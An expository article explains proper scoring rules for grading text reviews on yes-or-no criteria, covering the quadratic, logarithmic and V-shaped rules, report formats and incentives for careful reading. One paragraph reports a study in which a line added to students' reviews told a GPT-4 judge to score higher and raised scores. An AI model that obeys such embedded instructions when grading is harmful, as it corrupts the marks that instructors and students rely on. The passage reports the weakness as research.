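# Proper scoring rules for evaluators who judge text on several yes-or-no criteria

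## What a proper scoring rule is and why evaluators of text need one

A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding judgements made under uncertainty, designed so that people can expect to do best by saying what they believe. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea from the 1950s onwards, mostly for forecasts like "a 70% chance of rain". More recently, computer scientists have applied it to written judgements, especially students' comments on each other's homework.

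Suppose a student hands in a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by checking the first one (the base case) and showing that whenever the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next (the induction step). A reviewer, who might be a classmate or a language model, writes a paragraph about the proof. Four questions matter: is the induction hypothesis misstated, is the base case flawed, is the induction step flawed, and is the writing unclear?

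Someone must now judge how good that paragraph is. In a course with peer grading, the reviews count towards the reviewers' own marks, and an instructor who has to grade every review by hand saves little work by having the class do the grading. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, designed a scoring scheme for such courses, and the four questions above are close to their own example. Research funders have the same problem on a larger scale. In a European Science Foundation survey of 30 funding organisations, over 60% routinely assessed the quality of all the reviews they received.

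The *evaluator* is the person or AI model that judges the text and receives a score for the judgement. A *criterion* is a yes-or-no question about the text, such as "is the base case flawed?". The *state* is the answer used to compute the score, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It comes from a *reference*, a trusted judgement such as the instructor's own review of the same proof. The *report* is the evaluator's answer to a criterion, for now a probability between 0 and 1.

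Evaluators also know something about a submission before they read it. If 20% of the class's submissions have a flawed base case, an evaluator who has not yet read the proof should put the probability of that flaw at 0.2. This probability is the *prior*, and the evaluator's updated probability after reading is the *posterior*.

### A sensible-looking score that rewards exaggeration

Scoring a report by its distance from the state can reward an evaluator for exaggerating. Suppose the evaluator has read the proof and believes, with probability 0.7, that the base case is flawed. Let r be the report and θ the state, which is 1 if the base case is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and let the score be 1 − |r − θ|. A report of 0.7 scores 0.7 if the base case is flawed and 0.3 if it is sound, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A report of 1 scores 1 if the base case is flawed and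 0 if it is sound, so its expected score is 0.70.

The honest report therefore has a much lower expected score. This problem is general, because the expected score under this rule is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end. Anyone who thinks a flaw more likely than not maximizes their expected score by reporting certainty that there is one, and anyone who thinks it less likely does so by reporting certainty that there is none. An evaluator who never reads the proof and reports the prior of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.68, but reporting that the base case is certainly fine raises it to 0.80. An instructor who used this rule would receive many confident reports of no flaw and couldn't tell which came from people who had read the proof.

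On a yes-or-no question, this score is the probability the evaluator gave to the correct answer. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) illustrates the same failure with a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities honestly and 0.70 if she falsely claims that sun is certain.

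Squaring the distance, so that the score is 1 − (r − θ)², fixes the rule. The honest report of 0.7 then scores 0.91 if the base case is flawed and 0.51 if it is sound, for an expected score of 0.79. Reporting 1 still has an expected score of 0.70. The table gives the expected scores of an evaluator whose belief is 0.7 under these two rules and a third that uses logarithms.

| Rule | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1 |
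|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − \|r − θ\| | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 − (r − θ)² | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ln r if yes, ln(1 − r) if no | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |

### The definition, and the two standard rules

Let q be the evaluator's true belief that the answer is yes, and let S(r, θ) be the score for report r when the state is θ. The rule S is *proper* if, for every belief q and every report r,

q·S(q, 1) + (1 − q)·S(q, 0) ≥ q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0).

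On the left is the expected score for telling the truth, and on the right the expected score for saying r. The evaluator's own belief supplies the weights on both sides. If the truth strictly beats every other report, the rule is *strictly proper*. The difference matters more than it may seem, since a rule that pays everyone the same amount whatever they say is proper too. No report does better than the truth, because no report does better than any other. (Neyman avoids the oddity by reserving the word "proper" for strictly proper rules.)

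The squared rule is the *quadratic* scoring rule, also known as the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. An evaluator who believes q and reports r has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². The evaluator controls only the last term, which is zero when r = q, so reporting q gives the highest expected score. Any other report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from q. If the evaluator believes 0.7, reporting 0.75 lowers the expected score by 0.0025, and reporting 1 lowers it by 0.09.

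The *logarithmic* rule, which dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of ln r if the answer is yes and ln(1 − r) if it is no. It is also strictly proper but much harsher at the extremes, so an evaluator who gives probability zero to something that turns out to be true scores minus infinity. Neyman recommends the rule where the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters. It is awkward for written reviews because people write "the base case is fine" rather than "I put the chance of a flaw at 3%". Read literally, the first statement puts the chance of a flaw at 0, and one such mistake would ruin a student's mark for the whole term. The rules that Wu and Hartline use for text keep every score between 0 and 1.

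Under both rules, multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant does not change which report is best, so an instructor can convert scores into marks or money in this way. But Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that meteorologists' "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

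### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

How many proper rules are there? Infinitely many, and a single construction produces all of them.

Under the quadratic rule, an honest evaluator who believes with probability q that the answer is yes has an expected score of G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). Plotted against q, this score forms a shallow U-shaped curve, with height 1 at both ends, where the evaluator is certain, and 0.75 in the middle. The tangent line to the curve at q = 0.7 has height 0.91 at q = 1 and 0.51 at q = 0. These are exactly the two scores that a report of 0.7 can receive.

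Choosing a report therefore means choosing a ruler, and the evaluator's expected score is the height of that ruler at their true belief. Because the bowl curves upwards, each ruler lies below it everywhere except where the two touch. So at a belief of 0.7, the highest ruler is the one that touches the bowl at 0.7. An evaluator who believes 0.7 but picks the ruler for 1 gets an expected score of 0.70, which is 0.09 below the bowl. Neyman uses this picture to prove properness, and the proof works for any strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards throughout.

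The argument also runs backwards. Fix any report under any proper rule, and its expected score is a straight line in the belief. An honest evaluator always gets the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. In formulas, with G′(r) for the slope of the ruler at r, Gneiting and Raftery give every regular proper rule for a yes-or-no question as

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r).

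("Regular" here excludes infinite scores, except for a report of certainty that turns out wrong.)

The result is usually named after John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. McCarthy announced it in 1956 without proofs, remarking that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" (*Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, 2021). In his 1971 version, Savage deliberately excluded the logarithmic rule because of its infinite penalties. Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971).

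The theorem lets a designer choose a scoring rule by choosing a convex function. A constant function produces a useless rule that gives everyone the same score. A convex function with a sharp corner at the prior produces the V-shaped rule, which is meant to reward careful reading.

### Calibration

An evaluator is *calibrated* if the reported probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the base cases that received a report of 0.7 should turn out flawed. Proper scoring rules encourage calibration, which is useful because whoever receives the reports can treat them as real probabilities when deciding, say, which proofs to send back.

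But calibration is easy to achieve. An evaluator could report 0.2 for every base case in the class without reading any of them. Since 20% are flawed, the reports would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish one proof from another. Gneiting and Raftery make the same observation about forecasts that merely repeat the historical average for the date. Such forecasts lack *sharpness*, the concentration of the probabilities near 0 and 1.

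The quadratic rule accounts for both. Over 100 proofs, the evaluator who always says 0.2 averages 0.84. Suppose another evaluator skims the proofs and marks 30 as suspicious, of which 18 are flawed. Of the other 70, 2 are flawed. An evaluator who reports those frequencies averages about 0.91. One who reads closely enough to get every base case right averages 1. All three are calibrated, but those who found out more about the proofs score higher.

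### Paying for length, agreement or a good impression

Simpler ways to reward a reviewer have flaws, though most instructors and editors would choose them over a proper scoring rule.

Length is a poor basis for rewarding reviewers, because they can easily add words once length counts, and readers are bad at discounting the extra words. A reviewer who writes more may have read more, and *On the peer review reports* (2023) finds that longer referee reports go with better-cited articles, though it cautions that its sample of reports may not be representative. But Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, found that padding alone can raise a review's rating. In a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, they padded ten reviews by hand, repeating the summary in other boxes, copying in the paper's abstract, and spelling out multiple-choice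 answers as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding new content. Then 458 people who had not seen the originals each rated one review, in either its short or its padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale, and the largest gain on any single question was for whether the review "covers all the required aspects".

Agreement with the majority looks more principled. Pay each evaluator 1 for matching what most of the others say about the base case, and 0 otherwise. Now imagine an evaluator who has found a subtle flaw and is nearly sure of it, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the others missed it. Reporting the flaw has an expected score of 0.3, and keeping quiet has 0.7. The scheme punishes exactly the reader it was supposed to find. Worse, if everybody calls every base case sound without reading, everybody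 collects full pay. (There are more careful ways to score evaluators against one another without a known truth, under the name of peer prediction, and they exist largely because this one fails.)

The remaining option is to have somebody read the review and say how good it is overall. The padding experiment is evidence against this, because its raters were giving overall impressions. Goldberg and colleagues also found, after controlling for length and quality, that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance. Raters of the same reviews disagreed with each other in 28% to 32% of comparisons.

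Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. Wu and Hartline asked GPT-4 to compare students' reviews with the instructor's and score each one. They then added a line to the end of the students' reviews telling the model to score a little higher. Average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned of such tricks. A newer model might well ignore that line, but its overall impression would still not guarantee that the honest review has the highest expected score, and neither would a person's. A proper scoring rule gives that guarantee, provided that the scheme reads the review correctly.

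### Truthful reports, careful reading and fair scores

Properness secures truthful reports. It does not secure two other things that an instructor wants, and it is easy to run them together.

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee careful reading. Under the quadratic rule, an evaluator who never opens a proof and honestly reports 0.2 averages 0.84 on the base case, and perfect knowledge adds only 0.16. If checking the base case is tedious, an evaluator may reasonably decide that the extra 0.16 is not worth the effort and honestly report 0.2 without reading. The instructor cannot simply scale up the scores, because marks have a maximum. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) examines which proper rule with bounded scores gives the strongest incentive to make the effort. For a single criterion it is the V-shaped rule, and the paper shows that the quadratic rule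 can give a much weaker incentive.

The other is that the scores should seem fair. A student who gets three criteria right and one wrong expects a better mark than a student who gets one right and three wrong, and a proper rule doesn't guarantee this. Wu and Hartline compared two proper rules on the numerical marks that students had given to each other's homework in two algorithms courses. One rule averages quadratic scores over all the items in the marking scheme. The other scores each student on a single item and is, in theory, better at inducing effort. They ranked the students by each rule and compared the rankings with the instructor's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The averaged quadratic rule reached 0.84 and 0.72 in the two courses, and the effort-inducing rule reached 0.44 and 0.49. The classes were small, with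 23 and 24 students, and an instructor's judgement of reviews is noisy, but the gap is wide in both courses. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by searching among the proper rules for the one whose scores come closest to a human grader's.

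## What an evaluator may report on each criterion

The quadratic and logarithmic rules take a probability as the report. A scheme can also accept less, such as "wrong", "fine" or no comment on the base case, or require much more than one probability per criterion. The set of reports a scheme accepts, its *report space*, limits what the instructor can learn, because no scoring rule can reward a distinction that the evaluator cannot express.

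For the four criteria of the induction proof, the main options are these.

| Report space | What the evaluator supplies | What an honest report reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | 15 probabilities | The whole belief | Nothing |
| One probability per criterion | 4 probabilities | The belief on each criterion | Links between criteria |
| Yes, no or abstain | 4 answers, each from 3 options | Roughly where each belief lies | Links and degrees of belief |
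| Yes or no | 4 answers, each from 2 options | On which side of a threshold each belief lies | Also whether the evaluator knew anything |

### A probability for every combination

Four yes-or-no criteria allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers, from a proof with no faults to a proof with all four. A complete belief gives each combination a probability. Because the sixteen probabilities sum to 1, the evaluator needs to report only fifteen of them, or 2^m − 1 for m criteria. Proper scoring rules extend to this case. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to the true combination. An instructor could therefore elicit a truthful report of the entire belief, at least from an evaluator able to state it.

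Few reviewers can give a probability for every combination of verdicts. For an induction proof judged on four criteria, they would have to estimate, for example, how likely it is that the hypothesis and the writing are fine but the base case and the induction step are both flawed. A full report requires fifteen such estimates for four criteria and 1,023 for ten.

Computing the score is also a burden. In *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, Azar and Micali (2012) count how many of the reported probabilities a rule has to look up. The logarithmic rule looks up only one, but its penalties have no limit. They prove that any deterministic, strictly proper rule with bounded scores must look up the probabilities of about a quarter of all the combinations. For 20 criteria, that is more than 260,000 probabilities per review. They also construct a randomized bounded rule that looks up only two.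 This solves the instructor's computing problem, but the reviewer must still report about a million probabilities.

Bayesian networks, which Azar and Micali mention, can give a more compact description. They give each criterion a probability conditional on the few others it depends on. If each of the four criteria depends only on the one before it, seven numbers are enough: one for the first criterion and two for each of the other three. But this requires knowing which criteria depend on which.

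### One probability per criterion

Asking for one probability per criterion cuts the report to m numbers. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* focuses on this format partly because it keeps communication reasonable. The instructor can score each number with a proper rule and average the scores. Each answer affects only the score on its own criterion, so the evaluator does best by reporting honestly on every criterion, even when the criteria are related.

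Separate reports on each criterion don't show how the criteria are related, though. Suppose that in one class the base case and the induction step always fail together, because a fifth of the students copied the same faulty model answer. In another class, each also fails in a fifth of the proofs, but independently.

| | Both flawed | Exactly one flawed | Neither flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws always together | 20% | 0% | 80% |
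| Flaws independent | 4% | 32% | 64% |

An evaluator who has not yet opened a proof honestly reports 0.2 and 0.2 in either class. An instructor who plans to return every proof with at least one of these flaws should expect 20 returns per hundred if the flaws always occur together and 36 if they are independent, but cannot tell from the reports which case holds. The instructor can find out by adding the criterion "are both flawed?". Its probability (0.2 in the first case, 0.04 in the second), together with the two separate ones, determines the joint distribution for that pair. Doing this for every pair among the four criteria adds six questions to the original four.

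Separate probabilities can also leave careful reading unrewarded. Suppose half of all proofs on an assignment misstate the hypothesis and half, independently, have a flawed base case. A careful reader works out that a proof has exactly one of these flaws, but not which. This rules out two of the four combinations, but the reader's probability for each flaw is still 0.5. A scheme that collects only separate probabilities therefore rewards this reader no more than someone who did not read the proof. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* shows that the incentives for effort under such schemes can fall arbitrarily far short of those under the best rule for the full distribution.

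### Which questions have a truthful scoring rule

An instructor might ask for something simpler than a probability, such as the more likely answer or how sure the reviewer is. Only some of these questions have a truthful scoring rule. A feature of a belief is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes its true value the single best report. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (2024), credit the idea to Osband (1985) and to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008).

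Squared distance elicits the mean, which on a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. Absolute distance elicits the median, which is why the rule 1 − |r − θ| rewarded exaggeration. If a reviewer believes the probability of yes is 0.7, the median of the state is 1, so the reviewer does best to report 1. The rule is still truthful if the question is which answer is more likely.

A confidence rating on its own is not elicitable. Suppose an instructor asks reviewers only "how sure are you about the base case?" A reviewer who puts the probability of a flaw at 0.2 and one who puts it at 0.8 should both write "80% sure". Under any truthful rule, "80% sure" must then have a higher expected score than "50% sure" at both beliefs. But the difference between the two expected scores is linear in the reviewer's belief, so if it is positive at 0.2 and 0.8, it is also positive at 0.5. Under any such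 rule, a reviewer who puts the probability at 0.5 would therefore gain by claiming to be 80% sure.

In general, the beliefs that share one correct report must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two beliefs in the set is also in the set. On a single yes-or-no criterion, a convex set is an unbroken interval, so 0.2 and 0.8 without the values between them do not form one. The remedy is to ask for the answer together with the confidence, which amounts to asking for a probability. Frongillo and Waggoner describe the same remedy for variance, which no rule elicits directly but which anyone can compute from two elicitable quantities, the mean and the mean of the squares.

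### When the form accepts only yes or no

Let A be the gain in score from answering correctly rather than incorrectly when the base case is flawed, and B the same gain when it is sound. An evaluator who believes the base case is flawed with probability q gets a higher expected score by saying yes if q·A > (1 − q)·B, or equivalently q > B/(A + B). Scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0 makes A and B equal, so the threshold is 0.5. Making a correct yes worth four times as much as a correct no lowers it to 0.2.

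The instructor can choose the threshold but learns only whether the evaluator's belief is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.5, beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce a yes. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (2009) covers the general problem, in which a respondent must pick exactly one of the given answers and is paid according to that answer and what turns out to be true. The straight-line argument shows that each answer can represent only an interval of beliefs. Adding options such as "perhaps flawed" narrows the intervals.

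Forced answers work worst when evaluators know nothing about the criterion. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reviewer who has not read the proof again expects 0.8 from calling the base case fine. Suppose 50 of 100 reviews come from people who checked the base case correctly and 50 from people who never looked, and one base case in five is flawed in each group. The careful reviewers report 10 flawed base cases and 40 sound ones, and the others report 50 sound ones. The instructor receives 90 verdicts of "fine", of which 50 are guesses and 10 are wrong, and cannot tell which are which. Lowering the threshold for reporting a flaw below 0.2 would only change the 50 guesses from "fine" to "flawed".

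One remedy is to let reviewers answer "I don't know", but abstaining must score at least as much as they would expect from guessing. Half a point, midway between the scores for a right and a wrong answer, is too little because the reviewer who has read nothing still expects 0.8 from guessing. A fixed score for abstaining must therefore be at least 0.8 here, and in general at least the prior probability of the more likely answer.

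Frongillo and Waggoner describe a standard version of abstention in machine learning, in which the report is "abstain" if no label has a probability of at least 0.5. This rule makes sense with many labels, but on a yes-or-no question one answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so an evaluator would never abstain.

### The know-it-or-not assumption and its inequalities

Wu and Hartline assume that on each criterion an evaluator either knows the state or has learned nothing about it, so the only possible beliefs are 1, 0 and the prior p. Under this *know-it-or-not assumption*, an evaluator can honestly report any possible belief with one of three answers: yes (1), no (0) or an abstention (⊥ in the papers), which they take to express the prior.

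With three reports and two states, six numbers make up the scoring rule for a criterion. Lu and colleagues state the conditions for properness, which come to six inequalities. An evaluator who knows the state must do at least as well by reporting it as by saying anything else:

S(1, 1) ≥ S(0, 1) and S(1, 1) ≥ S(⊥, 1),

S(0, 0) ≥ S(1, 0) and S(0, 0) ≥ S(⊥, 0).

An evaluator who has learned nothing must do at least as well by abstaining as by guessing either way. For r = 1 and for r = 0,

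p·S(⊥, 1) + (1 − p)·S(⊥, 0) ≥ p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

The half-point scheme satisfies the first four inequalities but fails the last condition for r = 0, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. A scheme can satisfy all six by starting from a proper rule for probabilities and scoring an abstention as if the evaluator had reported the prior. The quadratic rule with a prior of 0.2 gives these values.

| Report | Score if flawed | Score if sound | Expected score at a belief of 0.2 |
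|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Abstain | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Wu and Hartline define properness this way, by requiring that the three-way scores come from some proper rule for probabilities. They note that the definition by inequalities is equivalent. To recover a rule for probabilities from the inequalities, give each reported probability the score of whichever of the three answers has the highest expected score at that belief. In the ruler picture, the scheme has three rulers instead of infinitely many, and their upper edge is still convex.

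Like properness in general, the inequalities do not ensure careful reading: a scheme that pays 1 for every abstention can satisfy them all.

### Do reviewers really know it or not?

Wu and Hartline defend the assumption for settings where reading produces evidence that fully reveals the answer. They argue that their peer-grading data fit this description because students support the points in their reviews with evidence from the homework. Lu and colleagues likewise observe that reviews in their data either take a definite position on a point or contain no information about it.

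This is decent evidence about what students write, but the assumption is about what they believe. A student who is 85% sure may well write "the base case is wrong" because hedged reviews look weak. The assumption is also more plausible for some criteria than for others. A reviewer can check a base case by putting the first number into the formula and seeing whether the claim holds, but there is no comparable test for whether the writing is unclear. Because the state comes from the instructor's review, a reviewer can also be certain of a flaw and still unsure whether the instructor noticed it.

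Lu and colleagues give "the base case is likely correct" as an example of an uncertain statement, and read it as a 70% probability that the base case is correct, which leaves 30% for a flaw. But only 20% of the class have a flawed base case. On that reading, an evaluator who writes "the base case is probably fine" reports a higher probability of a flaw than one who says nothing. A reader who took the sentence as a plain "no flaw" would wrongly treat it as evidence against a flaw.

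Hedging also lowers the reviewer's expected score if the scheme scores "probably fine" as "no". At a belief of 0.3, the values in the table give an expected score of 0.70 for "no" and 0.78 for abstaining, so the reviewer would do better to leave the sentence out. Under these values, the best report is "no" for beliefs below 0.1, an abstention between 0.1 and 0.6, and "yes" above 0.6. A reviewer whose reading has raised the probability of a flaw from 0.2 to 0.55 therefore does best to abstain, although most instructors would want to know about the increase. An instructor can move these thresholds by changing the six values, but three reports can distinguish at most three intervals of belief.

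Another report space lets evaluators report partial knowledge. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) proposes that workers tick every option they believe could be correct. On a yes-or-no question, ticking both boxes resembles abstaining, but it covers any uncertain belief, not just the prior. The format is more useful with three or more options. For example, a reviewer asked where a proof by induction goes wrong could rule out the base case without choosing between the hypothesis and the induction step.

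### Who decides what the criteria are

In the courses Wu and Hartline studied, reviewers gave numerical marks on a fixed rubric. In the algorithms classes, its criteria were the answer or algorithm, the proof or analysis, and clarity. Reviewers can see such a list in advance and know which criteria they are leaving unanswered. For the written comments, a language model instead draws the criteria from the instructor's reviews of submissions to the same assignment. These criteria are much more specific, for example the base case and the induction step rather than "proof".

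It also means that a mistake can become a criterion only if the instructor mentioned it at least once. Each assignment in Lu and colleagues' data has about 6 to 8 submissions with an instructor's review, so a rare error may never become a criterion, and a student who spots it then earns nothing for catching it.

The prior comes from the same few reviews, and the scheme treats an abstention as a report of the prior, so any error in the prior affects the score for abstaining. Suppose the scheme uses a prior of 0.2, but reviewers who have read nothing correctly believe that only 5% of base cases are flawed. Under the values in the table, they expect a score of 0.95 from saying "no" and 0.93 from abstaining, so they guess "no".

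Lu and colleagues point out that the scheme stays proper even with the wrong list of criteria, as long as it correctly reads the reports and the states on the criteria listed. An evaluator still does best by reporting honestly on each criterion, but the reports are less useful. For example, Lu and colleagues' criteria for an assignment on comparing how fast functions grow include both "Part A is sound" and "part A details are clear". These overlap, so a single gap in the argument could count twice, and part A carries more weight than anyone decided to give it.

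The know-it-or-not assumption can also fail in ordinary reviewing when criteria are related. Suppose the induction step is flawed in 20% of all proofs but in half of those with a flawed base case. A reviewer who finds a flawed base case and stops there knows the answer to that criterion, but believes with probability 0.5 that the induction step is flawed, which is neither knowledge nor the prior of 0.2.

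The worst overlap is between opposites, such as when a list includes both "the base case is correct" and "the base case is flawed". To prevent this, Lu and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite before grouping similar ones, so that both belong to one criterion. The language model then decides whether a review supports the positive statement, the negative one or neither.

The wording of a criterion can cause trouble even without duplicates. One of Wu and Hartline's example criteria is the absence of typos, so a reviewer filling in a form would have to answer "no" to report typos. Negatives like this are easy to misread, although reversing a criterion makes no mathematical difference: the states swap places and a prior of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Recording the opposite of what a reviewer said can lower the score much more than recording nothing. Under the values in the table, a reviewer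 who correctly says that the base case is sound scores 1. If the scheme records an abstention instead, the score drops to 0.96, and if it records the opposite answer, the score drops to 0.

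## Scoring one yes-or-no criterion so that careful reading pays

Under the quadratic rule, checking the base case raises a reviewer's expected score from 0.84 to 1. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu look for the proper rule that maximizes this kind of gain.

The evaluator decides only whether to read, and reports the prior if they don't. Reading gives them a posterior they can't predict beforehand, though the possible posteriors average out to the prior. The gain from reading is the expected score after reading minus the expected score for reporting the prior. The designer chooses the proper rule that maximizes this gain, among those with scores between 0 and 1.

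The scores must have limits, because otherwise doubling every score would double the gain and the problem would have no solution. The objective must also be the difference between the scores earned with and without careful reading. If the designer maximized only the reader's score, a rule that gave everybody 0.99 would look almost perfect.

The instructor doesn't need to know how tedious each reviewer finds the work. Measure the cost of reading in the same units as the score. A reviewer reads if the gain exceeds that cost, so a larger gain can only bring in more readers. If costs in a class are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, a gain of 0.16 persuades 53% of the class to read and a gain of 0.2 persuades 67%. (This is for one criterion; *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) covers effort that reviewers can spread over several tasks.)

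### Deriving the V-shaped rule

Every proper rule comes from a convex curve G, where G(q) is the expected score of an honest evaluator with belief q. Reading therefore raises the expected score by the average of G(q) over the possible posteriors, minus G(p) at the prior p. A good curve is low at the prior and high at the posteriors that reading might produce.

Replacing any convex curve that respects the limits on the scores with two straight lines through its points at 0, p and 1 cannot reduce the gain. A convex curve never rises above the line segment between two of its points, so the new V-shaped curve is at least as high as the old one everywhere and equally high at p. Readers therefore do at least as well as before, while non-readers do the same as before.

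The new scores also stay within the limits. Each score is the height of a tangent line at 0 or 1, and the old curve's tangent lines at those two points were at least as steep as the arms of the V. Straightening the curve therefore cannot widen the range of scores.

How sharply can the V bend? Let k be the slope of the right arm minus the slope of the left arm, and extend both arms across the whole picture. They cross at p, so they are k(1 − p) apart at q = 1 and kp apart at q = 0. Each of these gaps is the difference between two scores for the same state, so neither can exceed 1. The sharpest permissible bend is

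k = 1/max(p, 1 − p).

The gain from reading is then k times the average of max(q − p, 0), which is the amount by which reading raises the belief above the prior, or zero if reading lowers the belief. The overall tilt of the V does not affect this gain because the posteriors average to p. This is why the designer needs to know the prior but not how informative the reading is.

A reader who learns the answer for certain raises their belief by 1 − p with probability p. Under the V-shaped rule, this reader gains p(1 − p)/max(p, 1 − p), which equals the smaller of p and 1 − p. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is p(1 − p). The V-shaped rule's advantage for this reader is largest when the prior p is one half, where it doubles the gain, and it nearly disappears when flaws are very rare or very common.

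The formula also limits how much any rule can reward checking. If 2% of base cases are flawed, no proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 can make checking raise the reviewer's expected score by more than 0.02. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* says that good rules reward a reviewer for spotting rarer mistakes. That is true of the score once a rare mistake has turned up, but before opening the proof the reviewer knows that it probably doesn't contain one, so the expected gain from checking is still small.

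### The scores when one proof in five is flawed

At a prior of 0.2, the bend is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the arms have slopes of −0.625 and 0.625 and the corner is at a height of 0.5, the scores are the heights of the two arms, extended as straight lines, at probabilities 0 and 1.

| Report | Score if flawed | Score if sound | Expected score at a belief of 0.2 | Expected score at a belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
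| Flawed | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Not flawed | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three reports have the same expected score at the prior, so an evaluator who has read nothing averages 0.5 whatever they report. One who knows every answer averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. Knowing the answers therefore adds 0.2, compared with 0.16 under the quadratic rule. Wu and Hartline explain the pattern in terms of surprise. In their account, a correct report of a flaw earns a high score because it goes against what the prior predicts, and a wrong report of "not flawed" earns the lowest score.

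The improvement from 0.16 to 0.2 is modest, and right-or-wrong scoring achieves it too. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing "not flawed" every time earns 0.8 and knowing every answer earns 1, a difference of 0.2. The V-shaped rule does better than right-or-wrong scoring when reading leaves some doubt, as it does for the evaluator from earlier who skims 100 proofs and marks 30 as suspicious. Of those 30, 18 are flawed, as are 2 of the other 70.

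| Rule | Reads nothing | Skims | Knows every answer | Gain from skimming | Gain from full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| V-shaped | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

This gap can widen as the evidence gets weaker. Suppose half of all base cases are flawed and reading moves the belief only to 0.4 or 0.6. The V-shaped rule for that prior gives a gain of 0.1, and the quadratic rule gives a gain of 0.01. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves more generally that when the best rule achieves a gain of c, the quadratic rule may achieve only c² in the worst case.

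### What a "yes" means under this rule

A reviewer who puts the probability of a flaw at 0.3 only suspects one, but according to the table should still report it, because reporting has an expected score of 0.5625 and abstaining has 0.5. Under the three-way version of the quadratic rule, the same reviewer would abstain until the probability reached 0.6.

The corner of the V is at the prior of 0.2, so "flawed" is the best report whenever the evaluator believes the probability of a flaw is above 0.2. A report of "flawed" therefore means only that a flaw is more likely than usual. Of the 30 flaws the skimming evaluator reports, 12 are false alarms. If reviewers flagged ten proofs, believing each had a 0.3 probability of being flawed, about seven would be sound.

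Whether this drawback matters depends on the criterion and on how the report is used. If the know-it-or-not assumption holds, as it roughly does for base cases, no reader is left at 0.3 and the V-shaped rule doesn't have this drawback. But many readers will be left at 0.3 when they judge whether the writing is unclear.

False alarms are also tolerable if the instructor uses the reports to decide where to look. By checking the 30 proofs that the skimming evaluator flagged, the instructor would find 18 of the 20 flawed base cases without opening the other 70 proofs. But if the report goes straight to the student who wrote the proof, the rule should not reward the reviewer for writing "your base case is wrong" on a 30% suspicion. The instructor can move the corner to 0.5, as right-or-wrong scoring does, so that a "yes" means "more likely than not", but the gain from skimming then drops from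 0.15 to 0.06 (see the table above).

Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.3 and 0.9 lie on the same arm of the V and receive the same score, so the reviewer has no reason to distinguish them.

The tie at the prior is also a problem, because someone who has read nothing can call every base case flawed without lowering their expected score. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* addresses this by mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule. With nine parts of the V-shaped rule to one part of the quadratic, an evaluator at the prior expects 0.534 from abstaining, 0.53 from "not flawed" and 0.47 from "flawed". Full knowledge still raises the expected score by 0.196 over abstaining. However, a reviewer who puts the probability of a flaw at 0.3 would still report one, since abstaining is now best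 only for beliefs between about 0.19 and 0.29.

### When the instructor is unsure of the prior

The quadratic rule for probabilities is the same for every prior, but the V-shaped rule depends on the prior, which an instructor usually has to estimate from a few graded proofs.

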